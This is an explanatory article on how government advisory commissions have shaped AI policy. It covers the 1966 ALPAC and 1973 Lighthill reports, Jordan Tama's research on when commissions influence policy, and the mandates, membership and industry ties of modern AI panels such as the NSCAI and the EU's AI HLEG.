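# How government advisory commissions have shaped AI policy

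## What advisory commissions are and which ones have dealt with AI

An advisory commission is a temporary panel, including people from outside government, that a government or legislature appoints to study a problem and recommend what to do. It has no power to make the decision itself. Since 2018, the United States, the European Union, Germany, the United Kingdom, California and the United Nations have consulted panels or reviewers of roughly this sort about artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to know how to fund the technology, prevent harm from it and keep up with other countries that are building it. Some of the advice is now law, though some had no effect.

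People have long argued about whether such panels are worth having. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) sets out both sides for members of the US Congress, which has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, including some to organise anniversaries. A commission can bring in expertise that legislators lack and stay with one problem for longer than they can. A bipartisan commission's proposals may also be easier for both parties to accept. Critics say that legislators use commissions to escape blame for hard decisions, and that Congress mostly ignores the reports it has paid for. A single commission costs from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million.

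### What counts as a commission

The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 US national security commissions for his book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), using a definition strict enough to count them. According to Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, Tama defines a commission as a body with at least two members, at least one of whom is a private citizen. An act of Congress or a directive from the executive branch creates it for a limited time. It has only advisory powers and must produce a final report within four years. The definition also fits other countries reasonably well if "parliament or government" replaces the two US branches.

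Each part of the definition excludes a similar kind of body. Regulators such as the US Federal Communications Commission are excluded because they make binding rules, and parliamentary committees because their members are legislators. Tama therefore leaves out the joint inquiry that two congressional committees held into the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the later 9/11 Commission, whose members came from outside Congress, is one of his main cases. Permanent advisory bodies are excluded because they are not temporary. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), for example, reports to Congress every year and can repeat a recommendation until somebody takes it up, whereas a temporary panel usually disbands before anyone has carried out its proposals and has to leave the follow-up to others.

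The requirement of two members matters for AI because governments have twice given the job to one person. Tama excluded a report on the 1996 Khobar Towers bombing in Saudi Arabia as the work of a single general, Wayne Downing. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, objected that Downing had led a task force. Still, a lone reviewer differs from a commission in having no colleagues to outvote and none who can publish a dissent.

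The line between advising and deciding can also be unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress on five occasions let a commission draw up a list of military bases to close or reorganise, and agreed in advance to consider the list under fast-track procedures. Legislators limited their own power to intervene so that none of them could be blamed for failing to save a local base. No AI panel has had comparable power.

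Tama also sorts commissions by their origin. A crisis commission, such as the 9/11 Commission, follows a disaster, an attack or a scandal. An agenda commission starts without one, to advance or explore a policy goal. An example is the Hart-Rudman Commission, which proposed a homeland security agency some months before the 9/11 attacks. The AI panels are also agenda commissions, because governments set them up without a disaster to respond to. According to Tama's figures, crisis commissions have had more of their advice adopted than agenda commissions.

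### Framing, racing and safety

An advisory commission's report recommends actions, but it also frames the problem, defining it in a way that makes some remedies look natural. For example, if a panel describes AI as a technology that a rival power may master first, research money, chip factories and visas for foreign engineers look like the obvious answers. Readers will think sooner of testing before sale and a duty to report accidents if the panel describes AI as a product that can injure its users.

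Race framing presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that one's own country must win, usually against China. For example, the preface to the 2021 *Final Report* of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) describes the commission's recommendations as "a strategy for winning the AI era".

Safety priorities are recommendations meant to prevent harm from AI systems, such as calls for testing, incident reporting, limits on use and human control. The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise on its AI strategy. The group drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human agency and oversight.

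A report can use race framing and also prioritize safety, because race framing describes the problem and safety priorities are a kind of remedy. Congress gave the NSCAI a single list of topics to examine, which included national competitiveness, technological advantage, the potential risks of military use, and ethical concerns. A panel can even use race framing to argue for testing, on the ground that soldiers will not rely on a system they distrust.

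Dahl noted that Tama's study did not directly account for how a commission frames its recommendations, and wondered whether a few "bumper sticker" proposals win more support than a long, detailed list. He was thinking more of simplicity than of rivalry or danger, but the same gap applies to recommendations framed around those.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

Expert advice was already changing how AI research was funded half a century before these panels. By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had been funding work on machine translation for about a decade, mainly to translate Russian documents. The translations were disappointing, and by 1964 the sponsors had become increasingly concerned, according to Hutchins (2014), a historian of the field. In October 1963 the foundation's director asked the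 National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three agencies, to set up a committee.

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members were linguists, a psychologist, an AI researcher and two people who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its progress.

*Language and Machines*, the 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), gave two grounds on which an agency could justify spending on automatic language processing. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise to bring early savings, perform much better or meet an operational need. The committee decided that the motive for much of the work had been practical and judged it on the second ground. It studied the government's whole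 demand for translation and found about 500 translators on the rolls of the US Employment Service in Washington, but not one request for a full-time translator. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," it wrote. The choice of standard did much to shape this conclusion, because it turned a question about what computers might do with language into one about procurement.

By that standard, machine translation did badly. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. ALPAC also cited an experiment by the American Institutes for Research, which gave readers human and machine translations of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower, and their comprehension was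 29 per cent lower. When a human editor corrected the output, the gap in comprehension narrowed to 13 per cent.

The report also printed samples from four then-current systems next to cleaner sentences from a 1954 demonstration, to show how little the field had advanced. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says this comparison was perhaps a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences and two of the four later systems were experimental prototypes. He still thinks the committee was right to be sceptical about the quality of the output.

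ALPAC saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended support for faster human translation, ways of measuring quality, and machine aids such as glossaries. It did not want research on language and computers to stop, but a second academy committee, which reviewed the report before publication, feared that readers would think it did. Pierce wrote a statement, included in a letter at the front of the report, asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres.

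Substantial US funding for machine translation then ended for some twenty years. ALPAC probably did more to keep funding from returning than to start the cuts, since the sponsors had doubts before the committee existed. Hutchins points out that projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had closed in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no money after 1963. But Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, found only a few US institutions still running projects and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose".

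### The Lighthill report of 1973

In Britain the doubts extended to AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view, and Lighthill spent two months on it. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found among Lighthill's papers expenses of £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. The council published his report in 1973 with comments by four other scientists.

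The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) bases its argument on a division of AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech or translating by machine. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, whose letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered general-purpose devices that imitate human abilities without doing any useful job in a person's place. Lighthill thought the aims of A and C were perfectly clear, but that each was more closely tied to its neighbouring fields (control engineering for A, biology and psychology for C) than to the other. In his view, AI was therefore a single field only if B connected them, and he judged B to have the most disappointing results and the weakest rationale of the three.

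He was also disappointed by theorem proving, where the number of possibilities to search grew so quickly that it cancelled out the gains from faster computers. He highly praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a small world of toy blocks, but added that one success did not establish a trend.

Donald Michie, who had built up the Edinburgh work, wrote a long defence of it. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side and coined the term "cognitive science" for the part of the subject he thought worth pursuing. Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). An overview published with the online text by Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982.

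Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to Lighthill and how independent he was. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, but also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar worked from Lighthill's own correspondence, and his more cautious account is safer to rely on.

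Haigh is more persuasive in disputing the wider claim that Lighthill set off an international "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a US professional society, had 1,241 members when the report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Where American laboratories did lose money, Haigh attributes it to Congress, which in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. But membership figures measure interest rather than grants, and they are weak evidence about Britain, where the damage may have been as bad as people remember. Lighthill disagreed, claiming in a November 1982 letter quoted by Agar that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh once Michie was no longer central to it.

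### The modern bodies

ALPAC and Lighthill advised funders on whether to support a line of research. The bodies in the table covered much wider subjects, from military strategy to the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

| Body | Years | Who appointed it | Members | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI (United States) | 2018–2021 | Congress and the executive branch | 15 | *Final Report*, with draft legislation |
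| AI HLEG (European Union) | 2018–2020 | European Commission | 52 | Ethics guidelines; 33 policy and investment recommendations |
| Data Ethics Commission (Germany) | 2018–2019 | Federal government | 16 | Opinion on data and algorithmic systems |
| USCC (United States) | Since 2000 | Party leaders in Congress | 12 | Annual report to Congress |
| High-level Advisory Body on AI (United Nations) | 2023–2024 | Secretary-General | 39 | *Governing AI for Humanity* |
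| AI Opportunities Action Plan review (United Kingdom) | 2024–2025 | Science and technology secretary | 1 | Plan with 50 recommendations |
| Frontier AI working group (California) | 2024–2025 | Governor | 3 co-leaders, with other contributors | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |

Two of the seven fall outside Tama's definition. The USCC is permanent, and the British review was the work of one man, the technology investor Matt Clifford, which makes it more like Lighthill's report than ALPAC's.

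## When commissions change policy, and how anyone can tell

The seven modern bodies could influence policy only by persuading people who had the power to act. Scholars have often doubted that commissions can do this. The legal scholar Mark Fenster put their influence between marginal and nil. But in 1975 Thomas Wolanin had traced the US government's response to 99 commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. Tama cites both in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* and tries to explain why some panels succeed when so many do not.

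### Tama's study of 51 panels

Tama's data cover all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006, and he drew on interviews with 209 commissioners, staff members and government officials. To measure a panel's influence, he checked whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also asked people who had served on the panel, or had handled its subject in government, to rate its effect on policy from 1 (no impact) to 5 (very large impact). According to Holsti and colleagues, the median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces, which reported in 1992, scored lowest, at 1.33.

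The two measures sometimes give different results. The National Commission on Terrorism, led by Paul Bremer, reported to Congress in 2000 and scored 3.08, slightly above the median, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which studied the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, scored only 2.78. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, credits it with several quiet changes, such as consolidating satellite surveillance and publishing the total intelligence budget. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown and was defending it, but he also pointed out that as few as two people rated some panels and that the median number of raters was six.

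Tama replied that officials would have known about changes behind the scenes and allowed for them in their ratings. That is plausible, and few people refused to take part; *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), a longer version of the data, gives a response rate of 79 per cent. But one enthusiast among two or three raters could raise a score considerably, so the scores are safer for comparing groups of commissions than for ranking individual ones.

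In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the statistical chapter of his book, Tama found evidence that panels have more influence if they follow a crisis, if the executive branch creates them or if they have a narrow mandate. A disaster or scandal makes existing policy unpopular and creates a demand for proposals. The executive branch can appoint a panel faster than Congress can, and its panels tend to be less politically divided, so they are more likely to report while politicians still feel pressure to act. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and reduces the number of officials and legislators who have to accept the result.

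Two panels that followed al-Qaeda's August 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania fit this account. An executive panel under William Crowe reviewed the bombings and prompted important improvements in embassy security, while the Bremer commission, which Congress created, prompted no reform. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of which branch appointed the panel from the effect of its mandate, because Crowe's panel also had the narrower subject.

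The 9/11 Commission, which scored highest of all the panels, fits the pattern less well because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Tama concluded that a commission's influence depends a lot on how its members work, as well as on its starting conditions.

### Crises and focal points

Tama explains the influence of commissions with an idea from bargaining theory, the focal point, which is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. After a disaster, politicians may all agree that something has to change but still block one another's plans. If a group of respected people from both parties, independent of the president and Congress, then signs a single proposal, politicians can support it without giving in to their opponents, and it becomes the plan that everyone discusses. Tama's term for this combination of independence, stature and bipartisanship is political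 credibility.

The Hart-Rudman Commission shows how much a crisis can increase a commission's influence. In January 2001 it warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The press barely covered the report, and President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's two chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal for a homeland security agency. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees (Tama, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, 2011). A congressional aide told Tama that without the commission there would be no department. The law passed just within the adoption test's two-year limit. If the attacks had come a few months later, the same proposal would probably have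 counted as a failure.

The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that the intelligence agencies had failed to detect the plot because they did not share information, and it proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee them all. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees initially opposed the change, but strong public support overcame their resistance, and Congress passed the Intelligence Reform Act before the end of the year. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, traces the idea back at least to a 1971 report. According to Tama, it gained political momentum only after the commission's five Republicans and five Democrats endorsed it together.

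A crisis can also produce a law without a commission, as the September 11 attacks did with the Patriot Act in 2001. And a commission can fail even when a president appoints it in response to a crisis. After the Detroit riots of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson set up the Kerner Commission on civil disorders. Its report blamed white racism for the conditions in American ghettos and sold more than two million copies, but it led to no significant change in policy. The report had embarrassed Johnson, whose support the commission needed, by implying that his social programmes were not working.

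### Unanimity, lobbying and expertise

More than two-thirds of the commissions in Tama's study issued unanimous reports. *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, Tama's article for the website Just Security, reports that governments adopted about half of the most important recommendations from unanimous panels and about a third of those from panels with dissenting members. Unanimity may not explain the whole gap, since a panel with an uncontroversial subject will find it easier both to agree and to win support.

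Members of a commission have more reason to agree than members of a congressional committee, who can gain publicity by dissenting. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, said that he and others chose not to write minority opinions that would have weakened the report. By contrast, 12 of the 18 members of President Barack Obama's 2010 fiscal commission were sitting members of Congress, with the usual party loyalties. Only 11 members approved the final plan for spending cuts and tax increases, and Congress did not adopt it.

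Lobbying after publication matters too. Members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money and kept campaigning after the commission closed. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission, admitted to Tama that "we didn't make a big push". In Tama's view, a commission also needs a champion inside government, though one may appear only after the report is out, as Lieberman did. On Dahl's question about "bumper sticker" proposals, Tama found no clear evidence that commissions with fewer recommendations do better. But journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of recommendations, so it helps to single out a few in the summary and in public statements.

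Two efforts to reform the US government also show what follow-up can do. President Ronald Reagan's 1982 Grace Commission had an executive committee of 161 business executives. By January 1984 the commission had produced nearly 2,500 recommendations, many of which needed legislation that Congress did not want. It then disbanded, and the government ignored most of the recommendations. Vice President Al Gore's 1993 review relied on 250 civil servants, whom Gore told to avoid proposing new laws and look for changes the administration could make itself. They listed 1,250 actions, President Bill Clinton began issuing orders to implement them, and the initiative continued until 1998. Its leaders eventually claimed to have carried out more than half of the actions.

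The Foundation for American Innovation's *Presidential Reform Commissions* (2024) attributes Gore's success to his plan for implementation and his use of government staff, but advises caution about the claimed total. Gore's review was barely a commission in Tama's sense, because it was mainly the government advising itself. It also had a great advantage over most panels, because the people who wrote the recommendations worked for the people who could order them carried out.

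Tama also tested the rival idea that commissions with greater expertise have more influence, and concluded that political credibility usually matters more than specialised knowledge. But it is less clear whom this credibility persuades. In four survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (*Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, 2017) found that Americans were no more likely to approve of a policy when a presidential commission was involved than when the president acted alone.

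In one experiment, which the researchers describe in The Conversation, respondents read about a policy of using independent investigators when police officers kill civilians. Some read that the federal government had issued the policy, and others that Obama had. A third group read that Obama had acted on the advice of his Task Force on 21st Century Policing, and a fourth also read about the expertise of its leaders. Mentioning the task force did not increase approval of Obama's handling of the issue or confidence that investigations would be fair.

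All four experiments involved Obama, about whom most respondents probably already had opinions, and he had created the policing task force himself. The results therefore do not rule out that a unanimous bipartisan panel could win over the public, as the 9/11 Commission appears to have done. They do suggest that legislators and officials are the audience that matters for most panels.

### How much adoption proves

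Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, came to a much bleaker conclusion than Tama. For her book *Spying Blind*, she tracked every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform from 1991 to 2001. Zegart (2007) counted 340, from a dozen studies. By the time of the 9/11 attacks, 268 (79 per cent) had led to no action, and the government had fully implemented only 35. The studies included prominent commissions, but also think tank task forces, a strategic plan by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Gore's review, so the figures are not a success rate for commissions alone.

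Tama gives two reasons why his findings differ from Zegart's. The first is that Zegart asked whether agencies had implemented a recommendation, while he asked only whether the government had adopted it. The second is that most of the intelligence commissions of the 1990s worked without a major crisis. The lack of a crisis probably explains more of the difference. Recommendations that led to no action would also have failed Tama's test, so the choice of standard can matter only for the 37 that led to some action but were not fully implemented. The studies published shortly before the attacks also had very little time to take effect.

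How much a success means still depends on the standard used. Dahl points out that Tama's standard is rather low: the Crowe panel meets it because spending on embassy security rose, although neither the bombings nor the panel changed how Americans saw the threat from terrorism. Partial adoption also counts as success. Congress created the director of national intelligence but withheld much of the control over budgets and staff that the 9/11 Commission had wanted. The commission's recommendations also led to a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Hastedt described in 2012 as virtually invisible.

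Tama's defence is that a disbanded commission cannot control what happens to its proposals, and that getting them enacted at all is an achievement for a body with no formal power. This is reasonable if the question is whether politicians take advice, but it leaves open whether the advice was good. A panel can also raise its adoption rate by recommending only what a government is already willing to do, and Tama accepts that getting bland recommendations adopted is no great achievement. For an AI panel, a high adoption rate would not by itself mean that anyone was safer or that the country had become better at building AI.

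### Showing that a commission made the difference

Even a low standard requires some evidence that the commission affected policy. Attributing a measure to a commission means showing that the government would not have adopted it otherwise. This is difficult because, as Tama found, other policymakers or experts had usually proposed a commission's recommendations before.

A hypothetical commission makes 60 recommendations. After two years the government has adopted 24 of them, and former members announce a success rate of 40 per cent. A researcher then finds that 15 of the 24 were in bills or agency plans before the report came out and would have gone ahead without it. The commission can therefore take credit for at most nine, or 15 per cent of its recommendations. The true figure may be lower, because a lobby group or a later event could have been responsible for some of the nine.

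The weak point in this calculation is the judgement that all 15 would have gone ahead without the commission. A proposal can sit in a bill for years with no prospect of passing, and the idea of a national intelligence director had been around for three decades. If five of the 15 were stuck until the commission endorsed them, the upper limit rises to 14 recommendations, or 23 per cent. Researchers therefore exaggerate a commission's influence if they simply match its report to later laws, but understate it if they subtract every earlier idea.

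Good evidence that a commission changed policy usually comes from inside the government. Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in February 2004, mainly to relieve political pressure after inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The commission made 74 proposals in March 2005, and a White House adviser, Frances Townsend, often met agency officials to press them to act. One proposal was to combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions. The bureau's director, Robert Mueller, opposed it, but within a year the FBI had a national security branch.

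According to Tama's interviews, the White House had not considered such a large reorganisation before the commission reported. A senior FBI official acknowledged that the bureau had resisted and that the report had prompted Bush to press for the change. This acknowledgement is more convincing than praise from the commission's members, because people who lost an argument have little reason to exaggerate a commission's importance. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama adds that such reforms often centralise policymaking, so presidents can use commissions to gain control over agencies, which fits the FBI case.

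Researchers can also compare places that had a commission with places that did not. *"Blue Ribbon" Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2015) examined US states between 2001 and 2010, when many were deciding whether to make health insurers cover autism. Some set up task forces to study the question. A recommendation from a task force made a state much more likely to adopt the requirement. Once the study accounted for recommendations, neither insurers nor autism advocacy groups directly influenced adoption, though both had influenced whether a task force existed and what it recommended.

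These were domestic panels that studied a continuing problem, so the finding weighs against Tama's pessimism about agenda commissions. It also suggests that interest groups do much of their work before a panel reports. But the comparison does not fully solve the attribution problem, because legislators who already favoured the requirement may have been more willing to create a task force that would support it.

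Whether a government appoints a commission depends partly on politics. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) compared British controversies that led to an official inquiry with a random sample of those that did not. The decision depended strongly on short-term efforts to avoid blame, media attention and the government's popularity. The study covered inquiries into past events and excluded policy advice panels, so it applies more directly to crisis commissions than to the AI bodies. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) found that Chilean governments from 1990 to 2022 used commissions more when many people disapproved of the president and crises were frequent, but less when a crisis was severe or prolonged.

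Public anger that leads a government to appoint a commission may also lead it to change policy, which complicates Tama's main finding. His statistics cannot separate the effect of the commission from the effect of the anger, because they compare commissions with one another and include no crises without a commission. The claim that commissions cause reform therefore rests on the case studies. An article from the Manhattan Institute also lists, as a condition of success, that both parties already agree the problem must be solved. Where they do, some reform may have been coming anyway, as in ALPAC's case.

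### What this research predicts for the AI bodies

Tama expects the pattern to hold for domestic issues and for other countries, but tested it only on US national security. In Norway, governments appoint temporary commissions on most major policy questions, so appointing one doesn't signal a crisis or deadlock. Christensen and Hesstvedt (2018), in *Expertisation or Greater Representation*, studied more than 1,500 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2016 and found that academics' participation rose markedly while that of interest groups held steady or declined. This suggests that Norwegian governments want expertise from their commissions more than Tama's account would imply, although the study measured membership, not influence. But Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 commission members with lists of election candidates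 and concluded that the commissions were more partisan than scholars had thought.

Applying Tama's categories to the AI bodies takes some judgement. The Congressional Research Service classes a commission as congressional if, among other things, Congress creates it, members of Congress appoint at least some of its members and it reports to Congress. That makes the NSCAI legislative, even though executive officials chose some of its commissioners. Outside the US federal government, the table below counts a panel as executive if a minister, a governor, the European Commission or the UN Secretary-General appointed it. These appointers' powers differ greatly, since a British minister can usually rely on a majority in Parliament, while the Secretary-General cannot commit any country to anything. Only the Californian group, which dealt with frontier AI alone, has a clearly narrow mandate.

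All seven are agenda bodies, so Tama's findings give little reason to expect policymakers to adopt much of what any of them recommends. But at least one commission has done better without a particular disaster to respond to. In *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, an article for the website Good Authority, Tama mentions a cybersecurity commission that had 25 of its recommendations enacted in a single annual defence bill. This suggests that, even without a crisis, recommendations can sometimes become law by being added to a bill that is certain or likely to pass.

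| Body | Crisis or agenda | Executive or legislative | Mandate | What the research would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI (United States) | Agenda | Legislative | Broad | Little adoption, unless members agree and lobby hard afterwards |
| AI HLEG (European Union) | Agenda | Executive | Broad | Limited adoption; 52 members make agreement harder |
| Data Ethics Commission (Germany) | Agenda | Executive | Broad | Limited adoption |
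| USCC (United States) | Agenda, but permanent | Legislative | Broad | Little adoption of any one report; Tama did not study permanent bodies |
| High-level Advisory Body on AI (United Nations) | Agenda | Executive | Broad | Little adoption, since member states must agree |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan review (United Kingdom) | Agenda | Executive | Broad | Limited adoption; a single author rules out dissent but brings no cross-party support |
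| Frontier AI working group (California) | Agenda | Executive | Narrow | The best prospects of the seven, though still without a crisis |

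## Who sets the question and who sits on the panel

Tama classified mandates as broad or narrow. Their wording also matters, because panel members learn from it what their sponsors hope to achieve and therefore which remedies will count as answers. ALPAC chose its own practical standard for judging machine translation. The modern AI panels had less freedom, because whoever appointed them had usually decided the purpose of the advice.

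### Four mandates

Congress created the NSCAI in the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly US defence policy law, which President Donald Trump signed in August 2018. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported at the time that the commission had to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defence. The list of topics was long, but the purpose was to advance the technology. A commission with that task can much more easily recommend research money, engineers, chips and faster purchasing than recommend that the United States build less AI or build it more slowly.

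Because the list also covered the risks, ethics and legal implications of military AI, the commissioners could include safety priorities, though mainly as conditions for using AI well. Their final report reflects both parts of the mandate. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, they recommended raising federal spending on AI research to $32 billion by 2026, a large tax credit for chip makers and a green card for everyone who earns an AI doctorate at an accredited American university. They also wanted an official in charge of responsible AI in every national security agency, a way for people to report irresponsible uses, and an international agreement never to automate the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the safety measures VentureBeat lists apply to governments' own use of AI, and few apply to products companies sell to the public.

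The law did not mention China. The commissioners themselves chose to frame AI as a race, although that was an obvious choice for a panel that had to study national competitiveness.

The USCC's mandate comes closer to requiring it. Congress set up the USCC in 2000 to report on "the national security implications" of trade and economic relations between the United States and China. Its members can take up AI or any other technology, but only as part of that relationship. Export controls, investment limits and public spending to stay ahead of China all fit the mandate, but rules to protect Americans from an American company's product fit only if somebody can connect them with China.

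The European Commission asked the AI HLEG for advice on future policy and on "ethical, legal and societal issues related to AI". A panel with those instructions tends to write about rights, principles and legal duties, and the AI HLEG did. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, says the group first produced ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, then recommendations on how to regulate the technology and distribute research funds. The EU had announced an investment of €20 billion, so companies had a direct financial interest in the recommendations.

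Putting the guidelines first also reduced the time for legal recommendations. In November 2018 the group stopped discussing laws because its members feared the guidelines would be late. That left only a few months for the recommendations, which the Commission wanted by June 2019. Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited DigitalEurope, a technology trade association that saw little need for stricter laws.

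In September 2024, after vetoing a bill on the safety of frontier AI, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to help develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. The word "guardrails" presumed some rules, so the group did not have to argue for regulation from scratch. "Workable" implied that those rules should be less demanding than the ones in the vetoed bill. The obvious answers to such a request are moderate measures, such as requiring developers to disclose their safety practices or report incidents.

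A commission's mandate does not fully determine what its report recommends. The NSCAI's members went well beyond defence, asking Congress to require civil liberties reports on new AI systems at federal agencies and proposing a private organisation with $1 billion to address inequality. It is also hard to say how much a mandate's wording contributes to a report's call for more investment, because politicians who want a technology to advance will both write a mandate to advance it and choose commissioners who agree.

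### Members and their interests

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the NSCAI. Four of the other 14 commissioners worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was chief scientist at Microsoft and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. The rest included former officials, researchers and two people connected with In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests for the US intelligence agencies, but nobody from a civil liberties group or a trade union.

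Critics objected that the commissioners' employers could profit from the spending the commission recommended. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon cancelled that contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among the same three companies and Google. All four are among the largest cloud providers in the country and might well have won the work without the commission. But a commissioner who recommends that the military buy more computing power has a conflict of interest if their employer sells it.

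Schmidt no longer ran a company, but CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission. CNBC found no indication that this broke any ethics rules.

When the commission voted on its final report in March 2021, Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 covered the technical foundations of future defence, including computing infrastructure, and chapter 11 covered federal support for AI research. VentureBeat names nobody else who abstained. A member who abstains only from the final vote may already have influenced the drafting.

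One reasonable defence of this membership is that much of the leading research in AI took place inside companies, which also owned most of the computing power, so a panel without them would have had to ask them for information anyway. Another is that neither the companies nor a single party chose the commissioners. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees picked 12, which gave Republicans and Democrats six each. The defense secretary chose two more and the commerce secretary one. This is close to the bipartisanship that Tama considers a source of political credibility. But both parties were happy to appoint technology executives, so the balance between parties did not ensure a balance between interests.

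Business had an even larger share of the AI HLEG. Klöver and Fanta count 23 representatives of companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among its 52 members. Including trade associations brings the total to 26, or half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, although the group's first job was to write ethics guidelines. Ten organisations in the group worked on consumer protection or civil rights.

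Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was a member of the group and thought industry was too dominant in it. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP in effect had three voices: its own AI expert, DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a different total, 56 members, perhaps because it includes people who joined later. Of these, 26 came from business, 21 from academia, six from civil society and three from public agencies. Thiébault Weber represented Europe's trade unions, whose confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. Weber complained that nobody outside the Commission knew the selection criteria. Internal documents showed that officials had planned for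 more civil society experts and fewer companies.

Counting members by employer may also understate industry's influence. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said that funders had no influence over the research or the advice, and Renda said that Google had played no part in the appointment.

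Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, suggested that funding from technology companies can influence expert advice without changing anyone's mind. In his account, academics who are critical of those companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund, so their views become less common among the experts whom governments consult. If Abdalla is right, declarations of interest will not solve the problem, because each expert can honestly declare that they are independent. Even Access Now, a digital rights group that criticized the industry's dominance of the AI HLEG, receives some funding from technology companies.

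The Commission defended its choices by citing the members' range of disciplines, views and countries. It said the group had few ethicists because its work was not only about ethics, and the second half of the mandate did go beyond ethics. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope's director and a member of the group, called it very diverse.

Members from industry changed at least one result. They objected to "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the group would have declared unacceptable in all circumstances, and the term disappeared from the guidelines. This fits Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty's finding that interest groups do much of their work before a panel reports.

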